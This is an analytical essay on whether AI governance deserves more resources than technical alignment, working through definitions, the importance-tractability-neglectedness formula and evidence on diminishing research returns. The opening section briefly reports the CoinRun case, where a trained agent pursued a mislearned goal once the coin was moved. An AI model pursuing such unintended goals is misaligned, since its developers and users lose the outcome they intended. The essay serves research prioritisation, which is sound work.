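# Problem scope and marginal returns in dividing effort between AI governance and technical alignment

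## What it means to say that alignment is part of AI governance

Technical alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals that their developers or users intend. Researchers worry that training can produce a capable system with the wrong goal. *AI Alignment*, a survey by Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), gives an example from the video game CoinRun. An agent trained with the coin at the end of the level kept heading there after experimenters moved the coin, and often ignored the coin itself. The agent still played competently, but it had learned a goal that matched the intended one only while the coin stayed in its original place. Alignment researchers look for training methods that avoid such mismatches and for ways to detect them before deployment.

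AI governance is broader than technical alignment. It includes laws on AI companies, agreements between states, audits, controls on the supply of AI chips, and the question of who holds power if machines can do most jobs. People who work on AI risk often describe technical alignment as one part of this wider problem. This is the containment claim. Writers mean several different things by "part of", and the meaning partly determines whether the claim implies that the wider problem, being bigger, should get more money and people.

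### Inside governance or beside it

In a 2020 essay, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote that AI governance is about how humanity can best "navigate the transition" to a world with advanced AI. That definition covers anything that makes the transition go better or worse. Dafoe's examples range from nuclear instability and mass unemployment to how the developer of a superintelligent system (one far more capable than any human) should share control over it. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals would clearly make the transition go worse, so alignment is part of AI governance under this definition.

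One reader, commenting on Dafoe's essay, found this too broad to be useful and asked why it helps to group a Manhattan Project for superintelligence with policies that protect equality in an economy full of ordinary AI. Another commenter answered that the two draw on overlapping expertise, and that nobody yet knew which problems in the field were most pressing. The reader objected that Dafoe's definition seemed synonymous with the whole AI risk problem, and guessed that people really meant "all the non-technical stuff". A commenter replied that this was "basically my favourite definition", but admitted that negative definitions aren't very satisfactory and suggested a positive one, that governance research describes the institutions and incentives around AI and studies how to navigate the transition. The reader kept the negative definition and doubted that any positive one would cover the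 same work.

Dafoe's definition places technical alignment inside AI governance, while the definition that the two commenters settled on places it outside, because it counts as governance only what remains once the technical work is set aside. Dafoe has used wording that fits either definition. His 2018 research agenda for the Future of Humanity Institute describes the governance problem as one of devising global norms, policies and institutions, which does not cover designing a training method. Yet a footnote in the 2020 essay credits the "navigate the transition" definition to that agenda. *Governing the AI Revolution*, an earlier set of Dafoe's slides, lists the "safety production function" among the things governance researchers should study. This is roughly how much extra it costs to make an advanced system safe, and his guesses include anything from 10% to 1,000% of development costs.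 Governance researchers want to estimate this cost, which alignment researchers are trying to reduce.

Calling governance "non-technical" doesn't cleanly separate it from alignment either, because some governance work is technical but isn't alignment. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) catalogues governance work for computer scientists and engineers, such as verifying where a chip is located, checking what data went into a model, and proving that auditors examined the system they claim to have examined. The paper leaves out technical work that directly improves the safety of AI systems, though it describes that work as highly relevant to governance.

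Other classifications put governance inside alignment. Ji and colleagues divide alignment into four areas: learning from human feedback, learning that holds up when conditions change, assurance (testing whether a trained system is in fact aligned), and governance. Their "governance" is narrower than Dafoe's, since it covers rules and audits that keep systems aligned and safe, so their scheme isn't an exact inverse of his. They also acknowledge that alignment has no universally accepted definition. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) uses "technical alignment" to mean a system's faithful execution of its operator's intentions, and adds a "sociotechnical alignment" that includes law, institutions, economic incentives and the question of whose intentions count. Most of what Dafoe calls governance would be alignment under that usage. *The problem with the word alignment* criticises the assumption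 that researchers can fully separate the technical problem of pointing an AI at some goals from the governance problem of choosing the goals. If that criticism is right, some work belongs to both fields however one divides them.

There is reason to be wary of arguing that one field deserves more resources because it contains the other, since the answer would depend on which map a funder used. The argument would favour governance under Dafoe's map, which places alignment within governance, but would favour alignment under a map like that of Ji and colleagues, which does the reverse.

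Here, AI governance in the broad sense means the whole problem Dafoe describes, the transition to advanced AI. Technical alignment is a narrower task, which *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) defines as ensuring that AI systems have the intended objectives, preferences and constraints. The rest of governance is everything in the broad sense except technical alignment: policy, institutions, law, advocacy and international coordination.

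### Three senses of containment

Even with the words fixed, "alignment is part of governance" can mean three things.

The statement that alignment is part of AI governance can mean that the alignment problem is one of the problems governance covers. This follows directly from Dafoe's definition of AI governance, so we can't infer from it how dangerous misaligned AI is or how much work remains.

Containment by condition is a claim about the world: a good outcome needs several things, and alignment is one of them. The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, states it flatly on its topic page *AI Governance*, where solving technical alignment is a necessary step towards AI that benefits society but "by no means sufficient". The fullest version comes from Stephen Casper (2022), in *Avoiding perpetual risk from TAI*. Casper, a computer scientist who works on AI safeguards,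 asks what must be true of the "TAI regime", his name for whatever set of actors controls transformative AI, if humanity is ever to leave the period of acute danger. He gives five requirements:

- Exclusivity: the regime keeps out people who would cause havoc if they joined it.
- Benevolence: it tries to secure a stable and good future and doesn't pursue evil or short-sighted goals.
- Stability: nobody overthrows it, and it doesn't degenerate.
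- Alignment: it solves alignment well enough that its own AI doesn't cause major risks.
- Resilience: it can respond to disasters and survive them.

Casper's opening summary lists only the first four, and he later calls resilience "really nice to have", so it may be more of a safety margin than a strict requirement. With or without resilience, alignment is one item on a short list, and several of the others are problems about people and institutions.

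The remaining sense is that alignment depends on governance. Alignment methods do good only if the companies and governments that build AI adopt them, and the research can't by itself ensure that they do.

Someone can accept one of these and reject another. By a 2025 exchange, Casper had come to think that existing alignment techniques are more likely than not already good enough for safety. On that view, alignment still belongs on the list of conditions, but the condition may already be met, and further research on it would add little. Another essential condition might be unmet and badly short of people, so being on the list doesn't show how much more work on a condition would help.

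One commenter on Casper's 2022 post doubted that the problem was about AI governance at all. If future technologies make irreversible destruction ever easier, the commenter wrote, the challenge is governance in general, or the governance of existential risk, and it isn't clear that a community focused on AI should take it on. Casper answered that many of the remedies are specific to AI, such as auditing models and influencing the hardware supply chain. The exchange poses a problem for the view that broader problems deserve more resources, because AI governance is itself part of a broader problem and, by the same reasoning, should give way to it.

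### The scope inference

The argument from containment to allocation, the scope inference, runs like this when written out:

1. AI governance in the broad sense is the whole problem of navigating the transition to advanced AI.
2. Technical alignment is one part of that problem.
3. So solving the whole problem would do at least as much good as solving the alignment part.
4. A problem whose solution would do more good deserves more people and money.
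5. So AI governance deserves more people and money than technical alignment.

Step 3 is sound enough, since solving the whole problem includes solving its parts. Step 4 is doubtful, and step 5 also has a less obvious fault. If governance includes alignment, every grant to an alignment team is also a grant to governance, so governance gets at least as much as alignment however funders divide their money. A funder choosing between a policy institute and an alignment team wants to know whether the *rest* of governance should get more. The fact that alignment is part of governance doesn't settle that, because most of the risk may still lie in the alignment part.

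Neither Dafoe nor Casper makes the argument in this bare form. Dafoe does call for a "broad and diverse portfolio" of research, policy influence and field building, because of uncertainty about which dynamics will matter most. He thinks concentrating on AI safety and on the groups at the cutting edge makes more sense the more weight someone gives to a single machine agent improving itself rapidly and gaining a decisive advantage. The broad field matters more as someone gives more weight to AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, whose harms spread through economies and militaries with no single culprit. But the lesson he draws from breadth is nearly the opposite of the one in step 5. He writes that a diverse portfolio still requires prioritization, and that choosing has become harder because a researcher who gives some weight to most areas has many more comparisons to make.

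Casper's 2022 post comes closer to the scope inference. He sorts safety work into three strategies: making it easier to build safer AI, making it harder to build less safe AI, and responding to problems as they arise. Alignment research belongs to the first, which serves only the alignment condition on his list. Regulators, audits and limits on hardware serve exclusivity and benevolence, while emergency powers and cybersecurity serve stability and resilience. He concludes that the two strategies outside alignment may be at least as important to work on, "if not more". This looks like counting conditions and giving each a share of effort. But he adds that the governance-heavy strategies are relatively neglected, a premise the scope inference lacks, and he suspects that alignment attracts researchers partly because its puzzles are more fun. He was also thinking about his own career and asked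 readers for feedback.

By 2025 Casper had taken a firmer position, arguing in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* that safety is a continuing struggle to keep institutions working, which no one will ever finish. He writes that alignment would be sufficient only if no catastrophe came from systemic effects and the people in control of AI were reliably benevolent and responsible, and he doubts both. He compares AI to nuclear technology. Engineers have more or less solved the nuclear "alignment" problem, since reactors rarely fail and bombs destroy cities when their owners want them to, but the danger of nuclear war persists for institutional reasons. He concludes that the safety community's core priorities should be government capacity, transparency and accountability, and preparation for disasters.

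Steven Byrnes, who works mainly on technical alignment, replied in the comments that Casper was arguing against a view almost nobody holds. He wrote that practically every researcher he could think of who works on aligning human-level AI also talks about governance and competitive races, and that none of this makes alignment unnecessary. He argued that to survive, humanity must either never build superintelligence, or both work out practices that would make it safe and ensure that the relevant people follow them. He thinks each of these is very hard. He compared alignment to the equipment and procedures of biosafety level 4, the strictest standard for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Some laboratories study potential pandemic viruses under much weaker precautions, which is a reason to press them to adopt the stricter ones but doesn't show that inventing those was a waste. His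 main complaint was that Casper wrote as though governance and alignment work were zero-sum.

Byrnes is right that "alignment isn't enough" supports doing other things too but doesn't settle how to divide effort between them. Casper makes further claims, however. In his answers he said that large parts of the safety community *act* as if alignment were sufficient, whatever they say, and that the frontier companies' focus on alignment is out of proportion to its usefulness. He also holds that progress in alignment speeds up AI development and makes misuse more dangerous. If these claims about what further alignment work achieves are true, they justify moving effort elsewhere, even if governance were the narrower field.

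Another commenter disputed the "neverending" part. This commenter argued that once systems much smarter than humans exist, most of today's coordination problems will be solvable with greater intelligence, so the institutional challenge will last a few decades at most, and that much of the handover to those systems is a technical matter. Casper answered that he doesn't expect AI to become so powerful and so embedded that human institutions lose control. The amount of governance work beyond alignment therefore depends on a forecast about AI, and the two disagree about that forecast.

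### Total, average and marginal return

Casper and Byrnes's underlying disagreement is about the value of more alignment work, given the work already under way. Economists call this the marginal return, which is the good that the next unit of effort does. People easily confuse it with the total return, which is everything the effort so far has achieved, and with the average return, which is the total divided by the units of effort.

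Suppose a student has two exams coming up. She has revised history for ten hours and gained 40 marks, an average of 4 marks an hour. But she has covered the main topics, and an eleventh hour would add only 1 mark. She has revised French for two hours and gained 6 marks, an average of 3 an hour, and another hour would add 3 more. History has the higher total and average return, but all she can decide now is where to spend the next hour, so she should spend it on French, where it would add more marks.

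A funder with one more grant to make, or a graduate choosing a career, is in the student's position. Step 4 of the scope inference compares the value of solving each problem completely, which is like comparing the marks available in each exam. But the marginal return also depends on how much progress a given amount of effort would make and how much effort is already going into the problem. This is why effective altruists, who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, consider a problem's tractability and neglectedness as well as its scale.

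Casper made much the same point in June 2026, in an interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*. He put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 10%, but said that the number matters less than how much people can change it. He also said that he would probably press a button to halt research on aligning smarter-than-human systems with their creators' goals, because he thinks it makes companies more willing to build and deploy dangerous systems. Many alignment researchers would reject that judgement, but it is the right kind of judgement to make because it is about the marginal return on one kind of alignment research, which it puts below zero, and doesn't depend on which field contains the other.

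## Why containment fixes the stakes but not the value of the next unit

Nobody can directly measure what one more alignment researcher or policy analyst would achieve, so comparing them requires estimates. Effective altruists usually estimate three things: how much good solving the whole problem would do, what share of it a given percentage increase in effort would solve, and how much effort is already going in. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives the marginal return.

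The amount of existing effort can matter more than the size of the problem. *Strategic Cause Selection*, by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), compares cancer with tuberculosis. Cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths, but cancer research gets about a hundred times as much money (over $80 billion a year, against $800 million). If a 1% rise in research funding would prevent the same share of deaths from each disease, the rise for cancer would prevent eight times as many deaths but cost a hundred times as much. The next dollar would therefore do about twelve times as much good on tuberculosis, even though curing cancer would do more good in total.

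### The three-factor formula

Let *R* be the effort going into a problem, in whatever unit suits the decision, such as researchers or dollars. Let *p*(*R*) be the share of the problem that this effort solves, from 0 to 1. Let *I*, for importance, be the problem's scale, meaning the good that solving all of it would do. The total good done is then

*I* × *p*(*R*)

If the scale is 50 and present effort solves a tenth of the problem, the total is 5. To find what the next unit adds, differentiate with respect to *R*. The scale is a constant, so the marginal return is

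*I* × *p*′(*R*)

where *p*′(*R*) is the slope of *p* at the present level of effort, or roughly the extra share of the problem that one more unit solves. (The slope is exact only for a tiny unit, but one person among several hundred is small enough.)

Most people have no feel for that slope. It's hard to say what fraction of the alignment problem one extra researcher would solve, except that it's small. So the formula's users multiply and divide by *R*, which leaves the answer unchanged but splits it into three factors:

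*I* × [*R* × *p*′(*R*)] × [1/*R*]

The middle factor is tractability, the share of the problem solved per 100% increase in effort, if progress continued at its present rate. The last factor, 1/*R*, is neglectedness, the proportional increase in effort from one more unit. One newcomer increases the effort of a 300-person field by a third of a percent, but that of a 1,200-person field by only a twelfth of a percent.

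The units cancel, as the EA Forum's *ITN framework* sets out on a site where effective altruists discuss their work (ITN stands for importance, tractability and neglectedness):

- Scale is good done per share of the problem solved.
- Tractability is share of the problem solved per percentage increase in effort.
- Neglectedness is percentage increase in effort per extra unit.

When scale, tractability and neglectedness are multiplied, "share of the problem solved" cancels because it is the denominator of scale and the numerator of tractability. "Percentage increase in effort" also cancels, because it is the denominator of tractability and the numerator of neglectedness. The result is the good done per extra unit of effort, which is the marginal return.

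The careers organisation 80,000 Hours uses a slightly different measure of tractability, which it calls solvability. Its *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines solvability as the fraction of a problem that doubling the effort on it would solve. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, which announced that definition, suggests that doubling the effort might remove 10 to 100% of the damage where progress is easy, but only 1% on a slow problem. Later units of effort usually achieve less than earlier ones, so a doubling solves less than the current slope of returns would suggest. If returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of effort solves the same additional share, it solves about 69% of that amount. The discount is the same for every problem with logarithmic returns, so it doesn't change how they rank.

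### Where the formula came from

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used two of the ideas in *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes* (2012). He proposed that philanthropists list all the causes they could work on and choose among them by "potential impact" and underinvestment by other philanthropists. He knew of no established philanthropist who did this explicitly. In *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs* (2013), he was looking for causes that received unusually little philanthropic money relative to their importance and tractability.

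Karnofsky also defined a cause, roughly, as a set of problems whose people and organisations are likely to interact, and which take overlapping knowledge to evaluate. This definition does not depend on whether one problem logically contains another. Judging a team that studies the inner workings of AI models may take very different knowledge from judging a campaign for an auditing law. If so, a funder following Karnofsky has a reason to put them in separate causes, even if both come under AI governance in Dafoe's broad sense.

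Owen Cotton-Barratt arrived at a similar formula in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) by working out how much to spend on a research problem when nobody knows how hard it is. He wrote *z* for the money spent so far and assumed that one more dollar raises the chance of success by *k*/*z*. If having the solution a year earlier is worth *B*, the expected benefit of that dollar is *kB*/*z*. Here *B* is the scale, 1/*z* the neglectedness and *k* the tractability. Cotton-Barratt hadn't set out to reproduce the three-factor model, and he took the match as some evidence that the model was robust. The strength of that evidence depends on the *k*/*z* assumption, because the neglectedness term comes from it.

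His example was nuclear fusion. He guessed that the world spends 5 billion dollars a year on it, that success would be worth 1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time people have spent a hundred times as much as they have so far. In his rough version of the formula, tractability is the chance of success divided by the natural logarithm of that hundredfold increase, or 0.5 divided by 4.6. The expected benefit is about 22 dollars for each dollar spent.

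The logarithm makes the estimate not very sensitive to difficulty. If that 50% chance required ten thousand times the spending so far, the estimate would fall only by half, to 11 dollars. But if the benefit of fusion were a hundred times smaller, it would fall to 22 cents. Cotton-Barratt concluded that tractability may matter less than scale or neglectedness when a problem is plausibly soluble and might turn out to be easy. He made exceptions for problems that are probably impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine, and for those nobody could solve soon, like sending people to other stars.

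80,000 Hours popularised the next version, which Robert Wiblin published in 2016 and updated in 2019, according to the EA Forum. It scores each factor, with two points for every tenfold difference, so that users can add scores instead of multiplying large numbers.

### What containment does prove

Containment does imply something about both scale and the next unit of effort.

AI governance as a whole has at least the scale of alignment, which is part of it (step 3 of the scope inference), unless solving the rest of governance as well would leave the world worse off than solving alignment alone. This sets a minimum for the stakes of governance but doesn't show how far they exceed it. Solving all of governance could be worth 1% more than solving alignment alone, or a hundred times more.

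Alignment is part of AI governance, so every way to spend the next unit of effort on alignment is also a way to spend it on governance. The best option in governance as a whole is therefore at least as good as the best option in alignment. If *a* is the value of the best next unit in alignment and *g* is the value of the best next unit in the rest of governance, the best next unit in the whole is worth max(*a*, *g*), which is at least *a*. This holds regardless of the shape of returns, the tractability of either area or how many people work in it.

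It also proves very little. The tallest person in France is at least as tall as the tallest person in Paris, because Paris is in France, but this doesn't show how tall the tallest person outside Paris is.

Governance contains alignment as France contains Paris, but the best next project in governance could be inside alignment or outside it. Suppose the best next unit of work in alignment is worth 5. If the best in the rest of governance is worth 2, the alignment project is the best in governance as a whole. If the best in the rest is worth 9, the best project overall is outside alignment. Containment holds in both cases, so a funder can't use it to tell which case she is in.

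The proof also applies only to the *best* option. Someone who donates to a fund that spreads money across the whole field isn't buying the best option, and may do less good than they would by donating to alignment alone.

### A worked example

In this invented example, technical alignment has a scale of 40 and receives 300 units of effort, while the rest of governance has a scale of 60 and receives 1,200 units. The whole problem therefore has a scale of 100 and receives 1,500 units.

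We also assume that returns are logarithmic in both fields, which Cotton-Barratt considers a reasonable first approximation in many cases. The share solved is then a constant plus *k* times the natural logarithm of *R*, so the slope is *k*/*R* and the tractability is *k*. We give both fields the same *k* and assume that progress in one doesn't change the value of progress in the other.

The next unit is worth 40*k*/300 in alignment and 60*k*/1,200 in the rest of governance. Since *k* appears in both, we can compare them without it, as 0.133 against 0.05. The next unit should go to alignment, where it does about 2.7 times as much good, although the rest of governance is the larger problem.

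That doesn't mean alignment should have more people overall than the rest. A planner who could reassign all 1,500 units would keep moving them into alignment until the next unit was worth the same in both fields, since further moves would lose more than they gained. With logarithmic returns, this happens when effort is proportional to scale, which means 600 units for alignment and 900 for the rest.

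| | Scale | Effort now | Value of next unit now | Effort at best split | Value of next unit at best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical alignment | 40 | 300 | 0.133*k* | 600 | 0.067*k* |
| Rest of governance | 60 | 1,200 | 0.050*k* | 900 | 0.067*k* |

The idea that bigger problems deserve more resources is partly true. Here the rest of governance deserves 60% of the total, but it already has 80%. Moving 300 units from it to alignment would lose about 17*k* of good there and gain about 28*k* in alignment. The net benefit is about the same as that of increasing effort in each field by 11%.

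Few policy lawyers will retrain as machine learning researchers, so a funder may be able to direct only the new arrivals. In that case, the next 500 units of effort should all go to alignment. This would raise alignment's total from 300 to 800, and another unit would then be worth the same in either field, since 40/800 equals 60/1,200.

If the efforts are swapped, so that alignment has 1,200 units and the rest of governance has 300, the next unit is worth 0.033*k* in alignment and 0.2*k* in the rest of governance. It should therefore go to the rest of governance, where it is worth six times as much. The best split is still 600 units for alignment and 900 for the rest. 80,000 Hours recommends that groups whose members coordinate ask both what the ideal allocation is and which way the present one should move. In this example, scale determines the ideal allocation, but the direction also depends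 on the present allocation.

Containment doesn't even establish that the rest of governance should have the larger total. If alignment had a scale of 80 and the rest 20, alignment would still be part of a problem with a scale of 100, but the best split would give alignment 1,200 units and the rest 300. In the original example, the rest of governance gets the larger total because its scale is 60 and alignment's is 40. Justifying those figures requires comparing the harm from misaligned AI with the harm from everything else that could go wrong.

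A factor of 2.7 also doesn't justify much confidence. It is less than one point on 80,000 Hours' scoring system. The organisation is reasonably confident in a ranking when scores differ by at least four points, a hundredfold difference in value, and regards three points or fewer as closer to a tie. The formula works best on enormous gaps, such as the one between global health, with about 300 billion dollars a year, and factory farming, with under 100 million. If the real figures for alignment and governance resembled the invented ones, the rest of governance would need to be only about 2.7 times as tractable as alignment to match it. Cotton-Barratt's reasons for thinking that tractability varies little still leave room for about a tenfold difference.

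### Counting alignment on one side only

An advocate for governance could make the rest of governance look better than it is by counting alignment as part of governance when estimating scale but not when measuring effort. In the invented example, the advocate might say that AI governance has a scale of 100, because it includes alignment, and receives 1,200 units of effort, because alignment researchers don't work on policy. That gives 100/1,200, or 0.083, but the correct figure for the rest of governance is 0.05.

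The error doesn't change the ranking in that example, but it can. Suppose only 600 units were going into the rest of governance. The next unit would be worth 60/600, or 0.1, still less than alignment's 0.133. But the advocate would get 100/600, or 0.167, and would wrongly send the money to governance, having counted the benefits of alignment without counting the people who work on it. 80,000 Hours warns against this, telling readers to assess scale and neglectedness together, using the same definition of the problem for both.

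When alignment is counted on both sides, AI governance as a whole scores lower than alignment, which is one of its parts. Governance has a scale of 100 and 1,500 units of effort, so the formula gives 0.067, half the figure for alignment. This doesn't contradict the containment proof, because 0.067 is an average. A funder would get that return by spreading a unit in proportion to present effort, with a fifth going to alignment and four-fifths to the rest of governance. The proof was about the best unit, which in this example is still an alignment unit worth 0.133.

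80,000 Hours observes that in other areas too, carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score higher than broad ones, so "combating malaria" looks more pressing than "global health", which contains it. So if breadth systematically affects the scores, it lowers them, contrary to the scope inference. But advocates for alignment could exploit this too, by comparing the most neglected area of alignment research with the whole of AI policy. A fair comparison would be between part of one field and part of the other, such as one kind of alignment research and one kind of policy work.

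The amount of effort the rest of governance receives is also hard to estimate. Judges, trade officials and competition regulators all affect how companies use AI, though few would say they work on AI governance. 80,000 Hours calls this indirect effort and gives the example of ageing, where most progress probably comes from biomedical research with other aims. It usually counts only direct effort and lowers its estimate of tractability to compensate.

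That works if the analyst does both. Suppose 200 of the 1,200 units in the rest of governance are direct, and a unit of direct effort achieves as much as a unit of indirect effort. Counting only the 200 makes the problem look six times as neglected. But a given percentage increase in direct effort adds a sixth as many units as the same percentage increase in all effort, so the tractability should be *k*/6. The two changes cancel, and the next unit is still worth 0.05*k*. An analyst who counts 200 units but leaves the tractability at *k* will get 0.3*k* and rank the rest of governance well above alignment.

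A broad definition can also take in problems that nobody knows how to influence. Suppose someone adds to AI governance the question of how a far-future civilisation should divide up other galaxies, and this raises the scale of the rest of governance from 60 to 600. Almost nobody works on the question, so the effort stays at 1,200. The policy institute asking for money has the same staff and plans, so it would do as much good as before, but that good is now a tenth as large a share of the problem. The correct tractability is therefore *k*/10, and the value of the next unit hasn't changed. Leaving the tractability at *k* would make the next unit appear to be worth ten times as much.

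### Whether the formula tells anyone anything new

John Halstead, then a researcher at Founders Pledge, which advises donors, objected to the formula itself. People use the three factors because they can't directly estimate how much good the next dollar would do, but the factors multiply to exactly that quantity. Halstead argued that anyone who can fill in all three must already have the information needed for a cost-effectiveness estimate, so it isn't clear why they should calculate the factors separately.

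Halstead wanted people to estimate the value of the next dollar directly where they could. He cited, for example, Jason Matheny's calculation that a $20 billion system for detecting and deflecting asteroids would do as much good as saving lives at $2.50 each. A donor can compare that with a health charity without knowing how much the world already spends on asteroids. Where direct estimates aren't possible, Halstead proposed a looser procedure. The donor first ranks problems by scale relative to present effort, then considers whether political opposition, weak incentives or the need for coordination would overturn the ranking.

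A commenter on Halstead's essay replied that the separate factors can be easier to judge than the final answer. For technical AI safety research, the commenter would struggle to say how much good another 1,000 dollars would do, or to tell whether somebody else's answer was sensible. It seemed somewhat easier to estimate how good it would be to solve the problem, how much of it doubling the money or researchers would solve, and how much people were already spending. The commenter admitted that the doubling question was the hardest of the three, and another reader didn't see how it was any easier than the question about 1,000 dollars, because both require some idea of what it would cost to solve the problem.

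Halstead is right that splitting a number into factors adds no information about the world, but people can know the factors better than they know the product. Someone who has measured a field's length and width can calculate its area instead of guessing it by eye. The other reader's doubt is harder to answer. If an analyst guesses the effect of doubling the effort by multiplying up a guess about the next dollar, the estimates aren't independent and the formula will just return the analyst's original opinion.

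Direct estimates have a serious weakness here too. 80,000 Hours says they are extremely hard to make for political advocacy, because circumstances keep shifting, and for original research, because nobody knows how long a discovery will take. Much of the rest of governance is political advocacy, and most of technical alignment is original research.

Coefficient Giving has grown more sceptical about estimating tractability. It now gives significantly more weight to importance than it did a decade ago and somewhat less to tractability, because a cause that looks hopeless in its second year may be tractable by its fifth. The relevant importance here is that of the rest of governance, excluding alignment, so this shift doesn't necessarily support the scope inference. And a funder who has no idea which field is more tractable might as well assume they are equal, as in the worked example, where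 the smaller problem came out ahead.

When a reader criticised his proposal to rank problems by scale relative to present effort, Halstead answered that the three-factor framework can still be useful when one problem clearly beats another on all three factors. For difficult, high-stakes choices, he wanted detailed arguments about what the work would achieve, such as whether technical AI safety research can make progress at all. Casper and Byrnes are debating a version of that question. If Casper is right that some alignment research does more harm than good, the slope *p*′(*R*) for that research is negative, and multiplying it by a larger scale makes the next unit more harmful.

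## How returns change as effort grows, and where breadth counts

In the worked example, the next unit of effort did about 2.7 times as much good in alignment as in the rest of governance. That figure depends on the assumption that returns are logarithmic. If the share solved grew with the square root of effort instead, later units would lose value more slowly and the ratio would fall to about 1.3. If returns were linear, meaning that each unit solved the same share of the problem, current effort wouldn't affect the comparison. The next unit would then do 1.5 times as much good in the rest of governance as in alignment, because the scale of the rest of governance is 60 and alignment's is 40.

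The scope inference would therefore give the right answer if returns never diminished and a unit of effort solved the same share of every problem. How wrong it is in practice depends partly on how fast returns diminish.

### Why returns tend to diminish

People usually start with the work that achieves the most for the effort. A policy team calls the most sympathetic legislators first, and a research group runs its most promising experiments first. Later effort goes to harder or less useful work, so returns fall, though we can't tell from this alone how fast.

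Cotton-Barratt's case for a logarithmic rate starts from ignorance. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* supposes that a problem has a difficulty *D*, such that *D* units of effort solve it completely and anything less achieves nothing. Nobody knows *D*, even to the nearest power of ten. Someone this uncertain has little reason to think that *D* is likelier to lie between 100 and 1,000 than between 1,000 and 10,000, so the essay treats every tenfold range within plausible limits as equally likely. If *x* is the lowest plausible difficulty and *y* the highest, the chance that *z* units are enough is

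ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*)

and the extra chance from one more unit is

1 / [*z* × ln(*y*/*x*)]

Suppose the effort a problem requires, *D*, could be anywhere from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, with a 25% chance of falling in each of the four tenfold ranges. The first 1,000 researcher-years give a 50% chance of success, and the next 9,000 add only 25 percentage points. Each doubling of effort adds the same 7.5 points. This smooth curve is an average over the possible values of *D*. In the problem's actual history, progress would jump from nothing to everything when effort reached *D*.

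Researchers who have spent 1,000 years on a problem without solving it also learn that it isn't one of the easy ones. Given that, the chance that the next researcher-year solves it is about 0.022% after 1,000 researcher-years and 0.0043% after 10,000. The chance falls fivefold instead of tenfold because the model assumes the problem can be solved within 100,000 researcher-years. With a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit, it falls tenfold. If the problem may be impossible, the result must be multiplied by the chance that it isn't.

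The argument fails where people know more about how difficult a task is. If the task includes 1,000 units of routine work that nobody can skip, the first 1,000 units of effort can't finish it. An audit regime for AI companies might have a minimum like this, since someone has to hire and train the auditors however well the law is written. If a slow but certain method takes 100,000 units, the chance of success jumps at that point.

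In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt argues that the returns to a whole field, which contains many problems, should also be roughly logarithmic. He assumes that the problems vary in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, with similar numbers in each tenfold range, and that harder problems aren't systematically more valuable. Solving all the problems in one range then takes ten times as much effort as solving all those in the range below, but does about the same good. He thinks this could describe lobbying for a set of related policies as well as research.

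Returns can be roughly logarithmic even if researchers don't choose their problems well. Cotton-Barratt modelled a field that works on 100 equally valuable problems at once, each 5% harder than the last, without knowing which are easy. If returns were logarithmic, doubling effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units would halve the value of the next unit. In the model, that value fell by a factor of only 1.4, because the field was running out of problems and concentrating on those left. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9. He doubts that the departure from logarithmic returns matters much in practice, since fields usually gain questions as they grow.

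Cotton-Barratt's assumption that a problem's value is unrelated to its difficulty is more doubtful for AI. If problems ten times as hard were also ten times as valuable, returns would be linear. An alignment researcher believes something close to this if they think that we can learn little from today's tractable problems about controlling superhuman systems, and that the hard problems carry most of the value. Cotton-Barratt also excludes fields where one discovery matters far more than any other, and recommends the single-problem model for those.

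### Evidence from other fields

If each doubling of resources yields the same number of discoveries, a field whose resources grow exponentially should make discoveries at a steady pace. Nicholas Rescher reported this pattern for first-rate scientific discoveries in 1978, and Cotton-Barratt finds it in American drug approvals, which have risen roughly in a straight line while research spending has grown exponentially. He grants that running out of easy drugs to find may not fully explain the pattern.

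The best-known evidence comes from an economics paper, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). It treats growth as the number of effective researchers multiplied by their productivity, and compares the two across industries, products and firms. Research effort rises substantially while productivity falls sharply. The paper's leading example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors that fit on a computer chip. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so doublings per researcher have fallen by about 94%.

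This fits logarithmic returns if a doubling is the right unit of progress. But chips hold roughly a million times as many transistors as they did then, so a doubling now adds about a million times as many, and each researcher adds over 50,000 times as many as before. Returns therefore diminish steeply when progress is measured in doublings but increase enormously when it is measured in transistors added. Neither alignment nor governance has an agreed unit of progress, so it is hard to apply this result to them.

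Productivity may have fallen partly because the average researcher has become less able. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that the most able people enter first, so average ability drops as a research sector expands. Using a growth model and earnings data, they conclude that average ability has fallen substantially, which accounts for a sizeable part of the decline in productivity. A funder who will get a less able recruit still faces diminishing returns, but an unusually able graduate shouldn't assume that her own contribution would be as small as the typical newcomer's.

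Others dispute that ideas are getting harder to find. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years. They found that patents per unit of research input had risen, and that a given percentage increase in research brought at least as large a percentage increase in patents as before. But firms' growth, after allowing for growth in their patents, had declined. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) uses US Census data on manufacturing from 1976 to 2018 and reports that the marginal returns to research rose sharply. It also finds that new technologies increasingly make rivals' technologies obsolete.

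These findings weaken the claim that research inevitably becomes less productive over the decades. They are weaker evidence against diminishing returns at a given moment, which is what a funder cares about. Better computers, for example, could raise returns from one decade to the next even if the thousandth researcher in any year still added less than the hundredth. Patents also vary greatly in importance, and a firm can profit from displacing a rival without society gaining as much.

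A field's size also seems to affect its returns. *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, an essay by an immunologist, describes Chu and Evans's study of 90 million papers, in which progress didn't keep pace with investment as fields became very large. New papers had more trouble gaining attention, and established ideas became harder to challenge.

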